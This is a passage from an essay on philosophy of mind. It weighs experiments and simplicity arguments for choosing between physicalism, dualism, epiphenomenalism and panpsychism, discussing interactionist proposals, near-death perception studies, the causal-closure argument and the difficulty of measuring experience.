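| Something else causes both | Leibniz's pre-established harmony; some quantum theories |
| The brain activity constitutes the experience | Physicalism |
| The experience constitutes the brain activity | Idealism; some panpsychism |
| Something else constitutes both | Neutral monism |

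Everyday correlations also have different explanations. Striking a match causes it to light. Asthma is common in Tucson, Arizona, because people who have it move there for the dry air. The air doesn't cause it. Lightning and thunder go together because, on Kriegel's account, colliding particles in a cloud cause both. Shoplifting goes with lawbreaking because it *is* a way of breaking the law, not a cause of it. Physicalists see the same relation between brain activity and experience. Leibniz thought that God had set mind and body running in step at the beginning of time. Neutral monists think that mind and matter both consist of something that is neither mental nor material.

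Experimenters can narrow these options a little by stimulating brains as well as recording from them. Masi describes an experiment in which stimulation of the thalamus roused macaques from stable anaesthesia. If experience caused brain activity and never the reverse, switching on the activity should not have brought the experience back. The result also counts against the view that something else causes both, because artificially producing one effect of a common cause should not normally produce the other. Leibniz could reply that God foresaw the stimulation and arranged for experience to return with it, but no experiment could count against a view defended in this way.

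Testing whether brain activity causes experience, as naturalistic dualists think, or constitutes it, as physicalists think, is much harder. Kriegel considers two possible tests, one of which is timing. A cause normally comes before its effect, whereas H₂O and the water it constitutes are present at the same time. So if the brain activity came slightly before the experience, it would seem to be a cause.

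Suppose, however, that activity A always leads to activity B a millisecond later, and that the experience begins at the same time as B. A physicalist will say that B is the experience, and a dualist will say that A caused the experience. The experience correlates with both A and B. An experimenter might block B to see whether the experience still occurs. If it does not, the dualist can say that B is the cause and that the experience begins a moment after B, and the disagreement starts again.

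There is also no independent way to time an experience. An experimenter can time brain activity with instruments, but only the participant can tell when an experience began, and noticing it takes time. To correct for that delay, the experimenter would have to know when the noticing occurs. But noticing is itself conscious, so this raises the original question again of whether a conscious event occurs together with its neural correlate or just after it.

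The other test is to look for a mechanism. A series of chemical steps leads from striking a match to the flame, but no steps lead from H₂O to water. If researchers found intermediate steps between brain activity and experience, that would suggest causation rather than identity. But naturalistic dualists agree with physicalists that researchers will find no such steps. The dualists think a fundamental law connects brain activity to experience, and fundamental laws have no underlying mechanism.

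Kriegel concludes that the two views may be empirically equivalent, in which case we would have to choose between them on grounds other than data, such as parsimony. He is not entirely persuaded, and recalls that Wittgenstein supposedly thought it nonsense that people would one day walk on the moon. His argument is convincing for the two views it compares, but they agree about everything the brain does, and interactionists disagree with them about some of it.

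### Looking for the mind's push

Interactionists ought to be able to say where the mind acts on the brain. In 1992 the Nobel Prize-winning neurophysiologist John Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck gave an unusually exact answer. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, the synapse releases a packet of transmitter only some of the time. Beck and Eccles proposed that each release depends on a quantum event that physical laws leave to chance, and that an intention makes release slightly more likely at many synapses at once.

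On this theory, when someone decides to lift a finger, synapses in the relevant part of the cortex should release packets more often than the physical conditions account for. Nobody has measured this in an awake person, which would require recording from very many synapses at once and knowing every physical influence on them. Ordinary physical changes, such as a rise in calcium inside the cell, also make release more likely, so a small excess would be hard to interpret.

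Benjamin Libet, a neuroscientist known for his experiments on the timing of decisions, suggested in 1994 that the brain produces a "conscious mental field", which is not any known physical field and can influence nerve cells. He proposed a test in which a surgeon who is about to remove a piece of a patient's cortex first cuts its nerve connections to the rest of the brain but keeps its blood supply intact. The experimenter then stimulates the isolated piece. If the patient reports a sensation, something other than nerve impulses must have carried the signal from that piece to the parts of the brain that produce speech.

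No one has reported doing this experiment. If it gave a positive result, researchers would first have to rule out an ordinary leak of current or chemicals. A negative result would count against Libet's field but not against Eccles's theory, which does not require messages to cross a gap between unconnected nerve cells.

Many philosophers think such searches are pointless because physics already excludes what they seek. They usually cite the conservation of energy, the law that the total energy of a closed system never changes. Justin Tiehen explains the objection with billiard balls in *Causation in Physics and in Physicalism*. A cue ball that strikes another ball and stops has transferred its energy. A non-physical mind has no mass, speed or charge, so it apparently has no energy to transfer. If it moved a ball, or a molecule in a synapse, energy would appear from nowhere. Leibniz used conservation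 laws against Descartes's view that a non-physical mind and the body act on each other, and Daniel Dennett has more recently used the conservation of energy in the same way.

Interactionists can answer that conservation of energy applies to closed systems, and that a brain is not closed if a mind acts on it. This is consistent, but it implies that bodies contain some energy that did not come from food. In the 1890s the physiologist Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter, a chamber that measures heat, and found that they gave off as much energy as their food supplied, to within about 1 per cent. That rules out a large supply of mental energy, but not the small amount needed to nudge a few thousand synapses.

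A mind might also act without supplying any energy. Dimitrijević (2019) argues that the energy objection works only against mental forces that accelerate things, as Newton's forces do, and that a mind might instead redistribute energy that is already there. Eccles and Beck's mind would avoid the objection by changing only probabilities. But those probabilities would then differ from the ones quantum theory assigns, and an experimenter could look for the difference.

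Tiehen has a stranger reply. A bomber is on its way to destroy a target. An enemy plane would shoot the bomber down, but an escort shoots down the enemy first. The escort is one of the causes of the target's destruction, although it never touched the target or passed any energy to it. Now suppose a non-physical influence is about to stop a rolling billiard ball, and a second non-physical influence prevents the first from doing so. The ball rolls on exactly as physics predicts, yet the second influence helped cause its motion.

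Tiehen uses this only to show that the laws of physics do not logically imply causal closure, but Sophie Gibb has developed a similar dualist account of how the mind affects behaviour. The story is far-fetched, and nothing in physiology suggests that anything is poised to interfere with people's arms. But a mind that acted only by preventing interference would leave the physical world looking just as physicalists expect, so even interactionism has versions that no experiment could detect.

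### Consciousness and quantum theory

Other proposals place the mind's influence in quantum physics. Before a measurement, a particle can be in a superposition, roughly a combination of several positions, without being in any one of them. After the measurement, it has one position. Physicists call this change the collapse of the wave function, and they disagree about what causes it and whether it really happens. In 1961 Eugene Wigner suggested that the observer's consciousness causes it.

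Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen have tried to turn this suggestion into an exact theory. In the simplest version, conscious states can never be in superposition, so a brain about to enter such a superposition collapses at once. That version is false because it implies that nobody would ever wake up. Measuring a quantum system often enough stops it from changing, which physicists call the quantum Zeno effect. A sleeping brain would begin to wake by entering a superposition of asleep and very slightly awake. An immediate collapse would almost always return it to sleep, and the same thing would happen each time it began to wake again.

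Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of conscious states to last for a while and to collapse faster the more the states differ. They use Φ, a quantity from integrated information theory, as an example of how to measure the difference. In principle, experimenters could test the theory by building a quantum computer with a high Φ, putting it into a superposition of states that differ in Φ, and checking whether the superposition lasts as long as standard quantum theory predicts. If it does, that version of the theory is wrong.

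If it collapsed early, physicists would have discovered a new law, but they would not have refuted physicalism. Φ depends only on how a system is organised physically, so a physicalist could say that integrated information causes the collapse and that experience is nothing more than integrated information. Chalmers could say that the experience causes the collapse and that Φ only indicates how much experience there is. The result would bring consciousness, or at least its physical correlate, into basic physics without settling their disagreement.

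The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent wants a wider search for departures from quantum theory. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) mentions proposals to look for anomalous outputs from quantum computers, to experiment on living organisms, and to repeat Bell experiments with two human observers, far apart, each looking directly at the results at their end. If a measurement is complete only when someone becomes aware of it, experiments with automatic detectors have not tested quite what physicists assumed.

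Experiments have so far found no sign of new physical laws connected with consciousness. Kent notes that existing physics describes living creatures very well and that nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly, so any new effect would have to be very subtle. Kent still gives a probability of 20 per cent to there being such laws, and 15 per cent to such laws making an effective consciousness meter possible, based on philosophical arguments for them. Kent admits that many readers will find these estimates high.

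### Pictures that face the ceiling

People have long believed that the mind can leave the body and perceive without it. Some people whose hearts have stopped remember watching their own resuscitation from above, and doctors have tried to check such memories in the AWARE studies.

The first was *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* (2014). The Psi Encyclopedia, a psychical research society's reference work, describes its method in the article *AWARE NDE Studies*. Fifteen hospitals each put up 50 to 100 high shelves where staff were likely to resuscitate patients. Each shelf held a picture that faced the ceiling and was visible only from above.

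The hospitals recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests, which 330 patients survived. The researchers interviewed 140 of them, and 101 also completed a longer interview. Of these, nine had what the researchers classed as near-death experiences, and two recalled seeing and hearing events from their resuscitation. The researchers could verify one of these two accounts, which seemed to come from a period when they would not have expected the patient's brain to be working. But neither patient had been in a room with a shelf, so the test that could have produced a result hard for physicalists to explain never took place.

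*AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) tested patients during resuscitation at 25 sites. A computer showed a picture while headphones played sounds, and sensors recorded brain waves and oxygen. There were 567 cardiac arrests and 53 survivors. The researchers interviewed 28 of the survivors, and 11 of those had memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness. Nobody identified the picture, and one person identified the sound.

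The brain recordings make that one success less remarkable. Although the patients' brains were very short of oxygen, some showed normal electrical activity as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation. According to *Lapses of the Heart*, a study of what patients report after cardiac arrest, areas of the brain with no, low and increased blood flow may coexist for some time, so patches may remain active. With a partly working brain, a patient may simply have heard something through the headphones.

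Ross, Jan and colleagues repeated the test on 36 patients whom surgeons had cooled to about 20 °C before deliberately stopping their circulation (*Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, 2025). None of the 35 patients interviewed remembered a picture or a word. When asked to name the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients said apple, pear and banana, the fruits played through the headphones. Ross and colleagues consider this a possible sign of learning without awareness. Without a comparison group who had not heard the recording, three correct answers out of 35 are very weak evidence of this.

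If several patients had described hidden pictures correctly, people would first have suspected the staff of leaking them. If there had been no leaks, physicalists would have been in serious difficulty. So would epiphenomenalists and naturalistic dualists, who also think that a person sees only when a brain is in the right state. The lack of successes is only weak evidence against minds that can leave the body, because so few patients survived and fewer still remembered looking down at anything, and it is not evidence against the other forms of dualism.

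### The causal argument for physicalism

No one, then, has found a non-physical influence on the brain. Physicalists have built their best-known argument on this failure. In the version that Tiehen takes from the philosopher David Papineau, it runs:

1. Every physical event has a complete physical cause, or at least physical causes that fix its probability.
2. Every mental event has physical effects.
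3. These effects do not all have two complete causes, one mental and one physical.
4. So mental events are physical events.

Suppose a toothache makes someone put a hand to their jaw. By premise 1, nerve activity was enough to move the hand. If the toothache is something other than nerve activity and also moved the hand, the movement had one more cause than it needed, like the death of a man hit at the same instant by two bullets, each enough to kill him. That can happen, but it would be bizarre if it happened every time anyone acted. It is easier to believe that the toothache is nerve activity.

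Premise 1 is causal closure, and nobody can establish it by reflection. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau argues that scientists came to accept it surprisingly late. The mechanists of the seventeenth century had allowed only a narrow range of physical causes, but Newton's followers accepted chemical, magnetic, vital and conscious mental forces as well as gravity and impact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the discovery of the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century narrowed the range again. Conservation didn't rule out mental forces altogether, since such a force might conserve energy as gravity does.

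On Papineau's account, physiologists completed the case for closure. By the middle of the twentieth century they understood the electrical and chemical workings of nerve cells in detail. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations deriving a squid's nerve impulse from the movement of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane. Papineau thinks it is no accident that the familiar arguments for physicalism appeared at about this time and all relied on closure. A blog post, *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, praises an earlier version of this history but notes that it is quick and sometimes openly speculative.

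The case for physicalism is therefore partly empirical, an induction from failed searches for special mental causes. In *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, Montero and Papineau (2005) argue that physiologists cannot yet account for every bodily movement, but that they should have found special mental causes by now if there were any, and they have not.

One objection is that researchers have looked for mental causes in the wrong place. Montero and Papineau compare this to looking for bats in a cellar only by day, when not seeing any tells you little. They reply that no other method has found mental causes either. This is a good reply to someone who believes in a strong mental force, but a weaker one to Eccles, who proposed a tiny effect at the synapses of people making decisions. Nobody has been able to check there, and experiments on a squid's nerve fibre in a dish involve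 no decision-making.

Critics also doubt that any form of closure the evidence supports would exclude dualism. The philosopher E. J. Lowe argued in *Causal closure principles and emergentism* that some dualist theories in which the mind emerges from the brain are consistent with the strongest plausible closure principle. Johannes Kleiner and Stephan Hartmann argue that, because of how experimenters measure experience, a science of consciousness cannot assume closure at all. Still, the inductive case for closure can be reasonable without being conclusive. Scientists gave up vital forces on similar evidence, and few people now think they did so too early.

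### Views that predict what physicalists predict

Epiphenomenalists avoid the causal argument by rejecting premise 2. They deny that the toothache moved the hand, so nothing about the hand's movement can count against their view. In *Varieties of Causal Closure*, the philosopher Barbara Montero compares non-physical effects of this kind to invisible fairies that never do anything. For all anyone knows, such fairies exist, but physicists would not have to change their theories if they did.

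People who reject epiphenomenalism therefore rely on arguments rather than experiments. If pain has no physical effects, someone who says "I am in pain" would have said it even without the pain. In the thesis *In Defence of Interactionism*, Ole Koksvik finds it incredible that people's experience should make no difference to whether their judgements about it are justified.

Kent prefers an argument from William James, which at least begins with an observation. Pain and pleasure seem well suited to keeping creatures alive, since injuries hurt and food tastes good. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have favoured creatures with the right ones, and it would be a strange coincidence that burns hurt. An epiphenomenalist can say that the laws connecting brains with feelings just happen to pair them this way. That is hard to believe but does not conflict with any data. Kent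 has not managed even to sketch a theory that gives feelings effects and explains why they fit so well.

Russellian panpsychists, named after Bertrand Russell, match physicalism's predictions for a different reason. Physicists can describe what an electron does, such as repel other electrons, but not what it is apart from what it does. Russellian panpsychists suggest that the electron is, in itself, a very simple experience. On this view experiences do have physical effects, because they are the very things whose behavior physicists describe. Russellian panpsychists don't expect to find an extra mental force, so failed searches for one do not count against their view.

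Some panpsychists want to make their view easier to refute. In *A Higher Dimension of Consciousness* (Jolij, 2022), the psychologist Jacob Jolij treats felt qualities as a further dimension of the universe. Each particle has a position in this dimension as well as in space and time. One possible position is "no experience", so rocks need not feel anything. Jolij then extends quantum uncertainty to the new dimension. One physical state would allow a range of possible experiences, as in probabilistic determination, and the more precisely one fixed a particle's position in space, the less certain its position in the dimension of experience would be.

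Jolij thinks the model is most likely wrong and offers it mainly to show how to make a metaphysical view testable. Nobody can yet measure the new dimension except by asking people what they feel, which brings back the difficulties of the quiet room. But the model makes claims that a Russellian panpsychist doesn't need to make, and those claims could turn out to be false.

The premise that rival theories of mind predict the same observations is therefore false in general. Eccles, Libet, and Chalmers and McQueen all proposed theories with consequences that an ordinary physicalist would not expect, though nobody has yet carried out the decisive tests. The premise does seem true of epiphenomenalism, Russellian panpsychism and any naturalistic dualism that accepts closure. Their defenders adopt the physicalist's whole account of what brains do, then add to it or reinterpret it. If physiologists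 search for another century and find no mental influence, most forms of interactionism will look even less likely, but that will give no one a reason to prefer physicalism to the views that share its account of the brain.

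## If the data fit several views equally, can simplicity decide?

People sometimes have good reason to choose between theories that fit the same data. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the Earth only a few thousand years earlier, complete with fossils of animals that had never lived. No fossil could refute him, because he expected the same fossils as geologists did. Geologists rejected his theory anyway, and hardly anyone thinks they were wrong to do so without an experiment.

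In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), his defence of the identity theory, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared epiphenomenalism to Gosse's theory. He thought no experiment could decide between epiphenomenalism and the identity theory, but that he could still say which was true because epiphenomenalism was needlessly complicated. Polger (2011), in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, finds in Smart's article the general thesis that metaphysical theories of mind make no competing predictions, so people should judge them by virtues such as simplicity.

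### Laws that dangle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes two ways a theory can be simple. Parsimony depends on how many kinds of thing the theory posits, and elegance depends on how few and how concise its basic principles are. Smart thought the identity theory was both more parsimonious and more elegant than dualism. A dualist posits sensations in addition to brain processes, while an identity theorist holds that sensations are brain processes.

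A dualist also needs laws to connect brain processes to sensations. Smart borrowed Herbert Feigl's name for them, "nomological danglers", because they would hang from the rest of science with nothing else depending on them. Basic laws of physics usually concern simple things, such as the force between two charges, but a basic law about seeing red would have to relate the experience to a pattern of activity across perhaps billions of neurons. Smart found it unbelievable that physics could explain everything except sensations, and that only sensations would need laws of this kind.

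Chalmers hopes to reduce this complexity by finding a few simple bridging principles rather than a separate law for every shade of red. Dualists can also make the more basic reply that simplicity favours the theory with fewer kinds of thing only if that theory leaves nothing out. Nineteenth-century physicists accepted electromagnetic fields as basic because they could not explain electricity and magnetism by mechanics alone. If zombies are possible, physicalism leaves out experience, so its simplicity does not count in its favour, just as simplicity would not count in favour of a physics that left out magnetism. Smart knew that he had to answer this kind of objection first, and he spent most of his article replying to objections.

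### Water and H₂O

In 1999 the philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker compared the identity theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. A chemist who believed that water always accompanies H₂O but is a different substance would have to ask why, and by what mechanism, the two always occur together. These questions do not arise if water *is* H₂O, because there is only one substance. Chemists never ruled out by experiment that lakes also contain a second, undetectable substance. They accept the identity because it makes their theory simpler and lets them explain why water boils and freezes as it does. Block and Stalnaker thought scientists could accept an identity between experience and brain activity on the same grounds.

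Chalmers and Frank Jackson answered that the cases differ. Someone who knew everything about the molecules could work out that H₂O fills the lakes and quenches thirst, which is what people mean by "water". But if Chalmers is right about the hard problem, nobody could work out from the physical facts that a brain was in pain. People would then have to add the claim that pain is brain activity to those facts, much as dualists add a law.

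Jaegwon Kim argued that identities do not explain correlations. Suppose someone asks why pain occurs whenever a certain brain process B occurs, and is told that pain is B. If pain is B, we can replace "pain" with "B", and the correlation becomes "B occurs whenever B occurs". The identity lets us restate the correlation as a triviality that needs no explanation, but it does not explain the correlation.

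Kim's objection counts against anyone who accepts the identity because it is the best *explanation* of the correlation. It is less of a problem for Smart. If Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens always turned up in the same towns, a biographer who learned that they were one man would have one fewer coincidence to explain, though he would not have explained a coincidence. An identity theorist can claim the same advantage over a dualist, who has to accept the connection between pain and B as a basic fact. This is an advantage only if having fewer basic facts makes a theory more likely to be true.

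### A head start that never changes

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows where simplicity would have to matter. For physicalism, epiphenomenalism and some evidence E, it gives

P(phys | E) / P(epi | E) = [P(phys) / P(epi)] × [P(E | phys) / P(E | epi)].

The left side compares how probable the views are given the evidence. The first ratio on the right compares their prior probabilities, meaning how probable they were before the evidence. The second compares their likelihoods, meaning how probable each view made the evidence.

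Suppose someone thinks physicalism is three times as probable as epiphenomenalism because it is simpler. If an experiment then produces a result that has a probability of 0.2 on both views, the new ratio is 3 × (0.2 / 0.2) = 3. After a thousand such experiments it is still 3 to 1, or 75 per cent to 25 per cent if these are the only two views. But if each result were even 1.1 times as probable on epiphenomenalism, twelve results would make epiphenomenalism slightly more probable than physicalism, because 1.1¹² is about 3.1.

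If two views give every observation the same probability, simplicity can favour one of them only through the prior. The calculation does not determine whether the prior odds should be 3 to 1, 300 to 1 or even. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher priors, but Sober (2026) recounts in *Ockham's Razor* Karl Popper's objection that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, every straight line is also a curve of the form y = A + Bx + Cx² with C equal to zero, so the claim that two quantities are related by a straight line cannot be more probable than the claim that they are related by some curve of that form.

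Brenner notes in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics* that two claims together are never more probable than either alone. So "There are brain processes" is at least as probable as "There are brain processes and also non-physical pains". But this does not make physicalism more probable than dualism, because physicalists also claim that there are no non-physical pains.

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes two versions of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not posit more than necessary. Someone who uses the "razor of silence" takes no position on things they do not need, while someone who uses the "razor of denial" concludes that those things do not exist. Researchers who set the metaphysical question aside need only the razor of silence, whereas Smart needed the razor of denial, which is harder to justify.

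### Why scientists prefer simpler theories

Many older defenders of the razor relied on God or on the economy of nature. Sober looks for reasons that do not assume the world is simple. Since *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (2002), he has suggested that no single justification may work everywhere. Steel's *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's 2015 book, describes the two justifications that Sober considers most important.

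Simpler hypotheses sometimes make the data more probable. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, gives the example of a lamp and a computer that go off at the same moment. A power cut is a simpler explanation than a burnt-out bulb plus a computer crash. It is also a better one, because it would make both go off together, whereas two separate faults could have happened hours apart. But if the owner had been away for six months and came home to find both off, the power cut would be the worse explanation, though still the simpler one. It would have to have begun shortly before the owner returned, whereas the bulb and the computer had half a year to fail. Huemer concludes that the simplicity of the power cut was never a separate point in its favour.

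Gosse's theory fails for the same reason. A God who could create the Earth in any state could have left out the fossils, or arranged them in an order that made no sense to geologists. The general claim that God created the Earth recently therefore gives the actual fossils a very low probability. Gosse could instead claim that God created exactly these fossils. That claim would fit the evidence perfectly, but it would have a very low prior probability, because God might have done countless other things.

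Sober's other justification comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model with more adjustable numbers can always fit existing data at least as well, but it may do so by fitting accidents that will not recur. Akaike showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data. One common form of the score is

log L − k,

where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the existing data, and k is how many adjustable numbers the model has.

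Suppose researchers want to predict how fast people pull their hands away from a hot plate. One model uses only recorded nerve activity, has two adjustable numbers, and has a log L of −50. A second model adds felt pain as a separate influence, with a third adjustable number for its strength, and fits slightly better, with a log L of −49.6. Subtracting one point for each adjustable number gives scores of −50 − 2 = −52 and −49.6 − 3 = −52.6, so researchers should expect the first model to predict better. This is a reason not to add a separate mental influence unless it raises log L by more than the one-point penalty for its extra number.

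An epiphenomenalist doesn't add such a push, so both sides would use the first model. In 1996, Sober asked whether a criterion for choosing between theories that make different predictions could also choose between theories that make the same ones, and he discussed Smart's argument as an example. Akaike's measure cannot help Smart, because it estimates predictive accuracy, and theories that make the same predictions are equally accurate.

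Sober later came to view most such arguments unfavourably, though his verdict varies from case to case. *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice* (Lange 2022) quotes him as finding that many fall short of the justified uses of parsimony in science, and lists the defence of physicalism among those he examined. Sober admits some scepticism towards philosophers who appeal to parsimony without any of the justifications he understands. As early as 1981, he doubted that identifying one thing with another is a use of Ockham's razor at all. An astronomer might deny that an extra planet exists, whereas an identity theorist accepts that pains exist and denies only that they are something besides brain processes.

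### Can physicalists borrow the scientists' reasons?

Huemer considers four reasons for preferring simpler theories in science and argues that none favours physicalism over dualism. The philosopher Darren Bradley replied in 2018 that most of them can favour physicalism.

Huemer and Bradley both doubt the argument from science's track record. According to that argument, scientists have preferred simple theories and have been very successful, which suggests that simplicity is a sign of truth. Huemer points out that philosophers have no comparable record of success, and that the argument doesn't explain why simplicity works in science, so nobody can tell whether it would work in philosophy too. Bradley thinks the argument is circular even for science, because one probably has to rely on simplicity already to infer that scientists have found the truth rather than just been lucky or deceived.

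Another reason to favor simpler theories is that there is no limit to how complicated a theory can be. An astronomer could posit one new planet, or two, or 83. The probabilities of these possibilities must add up to 1, so they must eventually become very small. For example, they could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Huemer thinks this is irrelevant to dualism, because the dispute is about how mental and physical states are related, not about how many kinds of state there are. Bradley answers that the two sides still disagree about how many basic kinds there are, and that someone could posit a third or fourth kind.

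The number of possible theories may also matter. If there are more complex theories than simple ones, and the two groups are equally probable, each complex theory gets a smaller share of the probability. Huemer replies that on questions of mind there seem to be more simple theories. Three theories have one basic kind of thing (physicalism, idealism and neutral monism), and only dualism has two. Bradley objects that nobody can know in advance that mind, matter and neutral stuff are the only candidates. With four possible kinds of stuff, there are four theories with one kind and six with two. If each group has a probability of 1/2, each one-kind theory gets 1/8 and each two-kind theory gets 1/12.

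Bradley's calculation shows that the argument can work in philosophy, but the advantage is small and depends on how many candidate kinds one counts. With four kinds, physicalism leads dualism by only 1.5 to 1. A lead of 3 to 1 requires seven kinds, which give seven one-kind theories with a probability of 1/14 each and 21 two-kind theories with a probability of 1/42 each. It is also unclear why the one-kind theories and the two-kind theories should each get a total probability of 1/2. And idealism gets exactly the same advantage as physicalism because it too posits only one kind of thing, so a preference for fewer kinds cannot by itself show that the one kind is physical.

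Huemer's favourite reason for preferring simpler theories is likelihood. Physicalists can adjust the identities between mental states and brain processes to fit any correlation, just as dualists can adjust the laws connecting mind and brain, so dualism is not the more flexible theory it seems to be. If pain had turned out to go with a different brain process, identity theorists would have said that pain was that process.

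Bradley thinks Huemer has picked the wrong evidence. The identity theory gains support from the existence of stable correlations between experience and the brain, not from the fact that pain goes with one process rather than another. An identity theorist has to expect each type of experience to go with a type of brain process, whereas a dualist could have accepted a world in which pains came and went regardless of the brain. Similarly, physicalists have to expect causal closure, but many dualists do not. Huemer objects that scientists have not yet traced every movement to a physical cause. Bradley's answer, which seems right, is that incomplete evidence can still raise a theory's probability.

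This helps physicalism against dualism in general, but not against the dualists Smart had in mind. Suppose physicalism starts with a probability of 1/2, interactionism with 1/4, and dualism that accepts closure and strict laws with 1/4. If the evidence ruled out interactionism completely, physicalism would rise to 2/3 and the remaining dualism to 1/3, so physicalism would still be twice as probable as that dualism. Bradley acknowledges that if dualism that rejects closure were already ruled out, closure would not favour physicalism. The likelihood reason therefore adds nothing to the case against epiphenomenalism or naturalistic dualism, though it may be a good reason to reject dualism that denies closure.

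Huemer notes that Smart later thought better of his appeal to simplicity. Other philosophers think scepticism about such appeals has gone too far. Brenner argues that someone who treats simplicity as a sign of truth in science needs a reason to stop doing so in metaphysics, and Brenner has not found one. This defence may be weaker than it looks, because Brenner also knows of no good argument that simplicity is a sign of truth in science. In *The Perils of Parsimony*, Roche (2018) argues against even the weak principle that the more parsimonious theory is more probable, other things being equal.

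### From correlation to identity

Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, want neuroscientists to stop being neutral about how brain activity relates to experience. They accept that "correlate" was a sensible word at first, but think researchers will eventually have to explain why the two occur together. They propose that brain activity and experience are identical.

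Polák and Marvan first argue that a neural correlate cannot cause the experience. A cause is different from its effect, so if brain process N causes a pain, the pain is something other than N. A materialist would then have to identify the pain with a second brain process, and that process would be the true correlate. C-fibre firing, for example, is only a precursor of pain. On their view, the pain itself is later activity in a system that probably includes parts of the prefrontal and insular cortex.

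This argument is a useful warning to researchers who call the same brain process both the cause of an experience and the experience itself. But it assumes materialism, so it will not persuade a naturalistic dualist, who accepts that brain activity produces something non-physical.

Polák and Marvan support the identity itself by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. They also think an identity would help research. Once scientists had identified lightning with electrical discharge, they could use everything they knew about either to understand the other. Critics fear that assuming an identity would bias the data, but Polák and Marvan reply that scientists often propose identities early and then test and refine them.

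The benefits are real but not exclusive to the identity theory. A dualist who thinks a strict law connects pain with a brain process can also use the process to predict facts about the pain. Assuming identity may also affect more than vocabulary, because Polák and Marvan prefer identity to other materialist views as well as to dualism. They doubt the functionalist view that quite different physical systems could have the same experience, and cite an experiment in which researchers rerouted nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets learned to use the visual signals, but they told things apart less well than normal ferrets.

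Polák and Marvan take this as a sign that when the material changes substantially, the experience changes too. A functionalist could reply that the experience changed because the new tissue did the job less well. Simplicity does not settle this disagreement, since neither side posits anything non-physical. Polák and Marvan concede that they have no conclusive argument against the other materialist views and that correlations do not directly prove identity.

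### Beyond experiment, but not beyond argument

The philosopher Amie Thomasson argues, roughly, that simplicity can matter only among theories that people can test. Scientists first use experiments to eliminate most theories and then choose among the few that remain, she says, whereas metaphysicians can rarely eliminate theories this way. Brenner replies that experiments never leave only a few possible theories, because infinitely many fit any finite set of data. Brenner adds that if simplicity is a sign of truth, it is one even before a theory is tested.

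Brenner's own example is less convincing. Biologists think all known life has a common ancestor, partly because this is simpler than several ancestors whose descendants happened to develop the same features. But separate ancestors would also make those shared features a surprising coincidence, so biologists can favor a common ancestor because it makes the evidence more likely, without preferring simplicity as such. Physicalism and epiphenomenalism do not differ in how likely they make the evidence.

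Gosse's theory is a better example of a claim that experiments can't test but that is still unreasonable to believe. People can also compare theories by their coherence, their completeness and, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests, how well they explain. The case for physicalism over its closest rivals is much weaker than the case for geology over Gosse, because it depends on a prior that nobody has shown how to set and on whether physicalists have left out experience. But people can still have better or worse reasons for their views on both. Someone who calls the question uninvestigable may be right that experiments won't settle it, but would need a further argument to show that all answers are equally reasonable.

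## Do the measurements already assume an answer?

The argument from simplicity is about which view of experience to prefer when several fit the data, and it takes those data as given. But experimenters measure experience only indirectly, by inferring what a participant experienced from a key press, a rating, an eye movement or a pattern of brain activity. If that inference worked only under some views of what experience is, the data would favour those views from the start.

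### From a key press to an experience

The simplest method is to ask participants whether they saw something. An experimenter flashes a word on a screen, and the participant presses one key for "seen" and another for "not seen". Many experimenters also ask how confident the participant feels. In a forced-choice task, the participant must say which of two words appeared, even if they think they saw nothing. No-report methods rely instead on an involuntary sign of what the participant experiences.

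| Method | What the experimenter records | What the experimenter assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "Seen" or "not seen" | People can usually tell what they experience |
| Confidence rating | How sure the participant feels | People feel surer when they consciously saw the thing |
| Forced choice | Whether the answer is correct | People who choose correctly probably saw something |
| No-report method | Eye movements or pupil size | The sign goes with the same experiences when nobody asks |

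*Why NCC research is not theory-neutral* (Pauen, 2021) describes a no-report version of the rivalry experiment by Stefan Frässle and colleagues. One eye saw a green grid moving right and the other a red grid moving left. People's eyes involuntarily follow whichever grid they currently see, so the researchers could identify it without asking. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was active when participants reported what they saw but not when they only watched. Frässle and colleagues concluded that this activity goes with reporting rather than seeing.

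Later results are more mixed. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) write in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that most no-report studies still link some parts of the prefrontal cortex with conscious vision.

No-report methods also depend on reports indirectly. Researchers trust the eye movement as a sign of seeing because it matched what people said they saw when asked. Bodily signs of pain depend on reports in the same way. Love points out that no such sign can prove or disprove another person's pain, and that self-report remains the gold standard.

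Even a perfect report of an experience leaves out some aspects of it. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if no reasonable method could establish whether two people in an experiment both have it. For example, nobody can check whether red looks the same to two participants. But both can say that orange looks more like red than like green, so an experimenter can compare how each person's colour experiences relate to one another.

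None of the assumptions in the table includes a claim about what experience is. A physicalist, a dualist and an idealist can all believe a healthy adult who says "I saw it", and an illusionist can accept the report as long as nobody takes "saw" to imply a further felt quality. But people who share an assumption may not have equally good reasons for it, and epiphenomenalists seem to have the weakest reasons.

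### Reports that the experience did not cause

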